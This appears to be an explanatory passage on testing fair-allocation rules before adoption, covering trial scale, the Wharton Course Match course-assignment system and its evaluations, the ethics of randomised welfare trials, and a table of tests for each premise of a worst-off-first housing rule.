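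Muralidharan and Niehaus (2017), in *Experimentation at Scale*, argue for larger trials and distinguish three ways a trial can be larger. It can draw its sample from a wider population, which helps to test premise 2. It can give the programme to more people or places, which shows whether a rule still works when ordinary officials run it for everyone. It can also randomise larger units, which makes spillovers visible. Muralidharan and Niehaus found that most trials published in the previous 15 years were small in all three ways, but that some large ones had succeeded. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) used an experiment in India to study how a better-run employment programme affected the wider economy.

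Using large units makes a trial's estimates less precise. Twenty towns of 100,000 people contain two million people, but a factory closure in one town can affect everybody there, so for many purposes the trial has closer to 20 independent observations than two million. A region must also be large enough to contain most of the spillovers, which is difficult for a good such as a donor heart that can travel hundreds of miles.

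### Course Match at Wharton

Few sharing rules have gone from theory through a laboratory to full use. One is the rule that the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, uses to assign course places. Each student gets a nearly equal budget of artificial money and reports how much they value each course. A computer then looks for prices at which the courses are neither too full nor needlessly empty, and buys each student the best timetable they can afford. In a large school, one student's report hardly affects prices, so students have little to gain by lying.

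The theory assumed that students could report their preferences perfectly, although a term might offer hundreds of millions of possible timetables. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Agents "Report Their Types"?*, tested how much this mattered. In a laboratory, 132 Wharton students, split into eight groups, chose among 25 real courses for the coming term. They used their own preferences, scoring courses from 1 to 100 and adjusting the scores for pairs of courses that went well or badly together. Researchers usually assign preferences in experiments of this kind, but that would have removed the difficulty that Budish and Kessler hoped to measure.

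Each student used both the new rule and the auction Wharton had at the time. They then compared pairs of complete timetables, which is much easier than scoring every course. The table shows these choices beside the preferences the computer inferred from the scores. The rest of the 132 students had equal results or no clear preference.

| Result | Students' direct choices | Preferences inferred from scores |
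|---|---|---|
| Preferred their timetable under the new rule | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred their timetable under the auction | 42 | 35 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the new rule | 40 | 35 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the auction | 23 | 4 |

The new rule did better on every measure, but its lead was much smaller when measured by the students' direct choices. Budish and Kessler conclude that mistakes in reporting did real harm but did not cancel out the benefits. The preferences inferred from students' scores give only an upper limit on those benefits, because the computer chose timetables to fit the same scores.

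The lead of 56 to 42 is also weak evidence on its own. If the two systems were equally good, a lead at least that large would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The results by group are more convincing, because six of the eight groups favoured the new rule and the other two were tied. Students had no direct stake in the outcome, which probably made their answers less careful.

The experiment led Wharton to adopt the rule in autumn 2013, under the name Course Match. In *Course Match*, Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017) compared the rule's first year with the last year of the auction.

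| Measure | Auction, 2012–13 | Course Match, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses in autumn | 32% | 13% |
| Inequality in the total price of second-year students' courses in autumn (Gini coefficient) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| The same inequality in spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Students who were satisfied with their timetable | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the system allocated courses fairly | 28% | 65% |
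| Students who thought the system was effective | 24% | 53% |

These are large changes, but the whole school switched at once, so there was no comparison group. The last row also exaggerates the improvement, because 43% of students had rated the auction effective in both 2010 and 2011. Budish became a director and part-owner of the company that Wharton set up in 2017 to market the system. Still, the laboratory test had correctly predicted the direction of the change.

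Researchers could not test everything in the laboratory, where groups had about 16 students each. The real system served about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. At that size, the prices could leave a course with more students than its room could hold, so the designers added a stage that adjusted prices until every course was within its limit. In spring 2014, the search for prices took seven servers 48 hours. Wharton also departed from the theory's principle of nearly equal budgets by giving second-year students larger budgets than first-years, because people at the school expected second-years to have priority.

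Researchers kept finding problems after the rule was in use. In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) describe students' reporting mistakes as the system's one major shortcoming. In their simulations, asking each student to compare ten pairs of timetables raised the benefit to the worst-off student by 17% to 29%.

In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a much faster version of the algorithm and a program that searched for ways students could gain by lying about their preferences. They ran the program on real data from three schools. It found few or no profitable lies at two of them, but at the third it found a simple one that the researchers had missed in over a year of work. The algorithm made small changes to students' budgets,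 within limits meant to prevent certain kinds of envy. By pretending not to value a course that had plenty of room, a student could appear to envy a classmate's timetable and still get the course. The researchers changed the limits so that such courses no longer affected the comparison, and profitable lies became much harder to find. The rule had met the theoretical standard of honesty for large markets even before this change, so a proof of that kind does not replace testing for profitable lies.

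According to *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024), several business schools have replaced bidding with this rule. A housing office should not expect the change to go as smoothly, because Wharton already satisfied several of the premises. The number of seats did not depend on who got them, the school had a complete list of its students, and each student was the best judge of their own timetable. The experiment could therefore mainly test the premise most in doubt, that students could report what they wanted.

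### Ethics and delay

Randomised trials of welfare rules can seem unethical because they deny some families a rule that might be better for them. This objection is strong when good evidence already favours one rule, or when the loss would be severe and permanent, as for a patient who needs a liver. It is weaker when nobody knows which rule is better. Introducing an untested rule everywhere is also an experiment on people, and one that is harder to learn from. If an office cannot change all its branches at once, drawing lots is a fair way to decide which go first.

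Residents cannot easily opt out of a trial that randomises whole towns, so an independent body should approve the trial and be able to stop it. The office should also guarantee every family a minimum of help whichever rule applies.

Trials can also be too slow. A tax rule may need years of observation, and a developer may replace an AI allocator within months. But an office can survey applicants and check a sample of their reports in a few weeks, then drop any rule that fails before it takes effect. When a decision cannot wait, the office can adopt a rule provisionally and introduce it in stages, so that it helps people while producing evidence. Large trials date back decades. One that began in New Jersey in the 1960s, which many consider the first large social experiment, tested a guaranteed income, much like the floor that the students preferred.

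Neither a trial nor a game can settle whether a principle is just. Suppose a trial shows that a worst-off-first rule gives the poorest tenth of families £5 more a week and costs everyone else £2. Two people can accept both figures and still disagree about whether to adopt the rule. A longer trial would make the figures more precise but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### A test for each premise

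The table uses the earlier example of the housing office that is considering worst-off-first because of the tree game. The office should spend its budget first on testing the premises that are most in doubt and would do the most damage if false.

| Premise | Test | Result that would support transfer | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The principle did well in the game | Repeat the tree game with a guaranteed floor and weighted priority as extra options | Most players still choose worst-off-first | Most players switch to another option |
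| 2. People act and judge the same way outside | Show the full rule to a random sample of applicants and taxpayers who know their own positions | A majority supports it, including many who would wait longer for a home | Only those who would gain support it |
| 3. Larger groups make no difference | Vary how many other people would benefit if the worst-off person did not come first | Support hardly changes between 3 and 100 others | Support collapses as the number grows |
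| 4. The allocator knows each person's position | Visit a random sample of applicants, and pay testers to try to deceive the office | The office finds the worst-off often enough to do more for them than a simpler rule would | Equal shares or a lottery would leave the worst-off with more |
| 5. The rule does not shrink what there is to share | Randomise whole towns, then follow earnings and the supply of homes for several years | Neither falls by enough to leave the worst-off with less | The worst-off end up with less than under another rule |
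| 6. The claimants are known and fall into clear groups | Run the rule in parallel under several groupings, and look for people in need who never applied | Nearly the same households come first each time, and few people are missing | The order depends on the grouping, or many of the worst-off are missing |
| 7. Benefit has one agreed measure | Rank the same applicants by income, overcrowding and health | The rankings mostly agree | Each measure puts different households first |
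| 8. The rule leaves the population as it was | Compare living conditions in towns with and without the rule, using a survey that plays no part in allocation | Conditions change in the same way in both | More people move into worse housing where doing so raises their priority |
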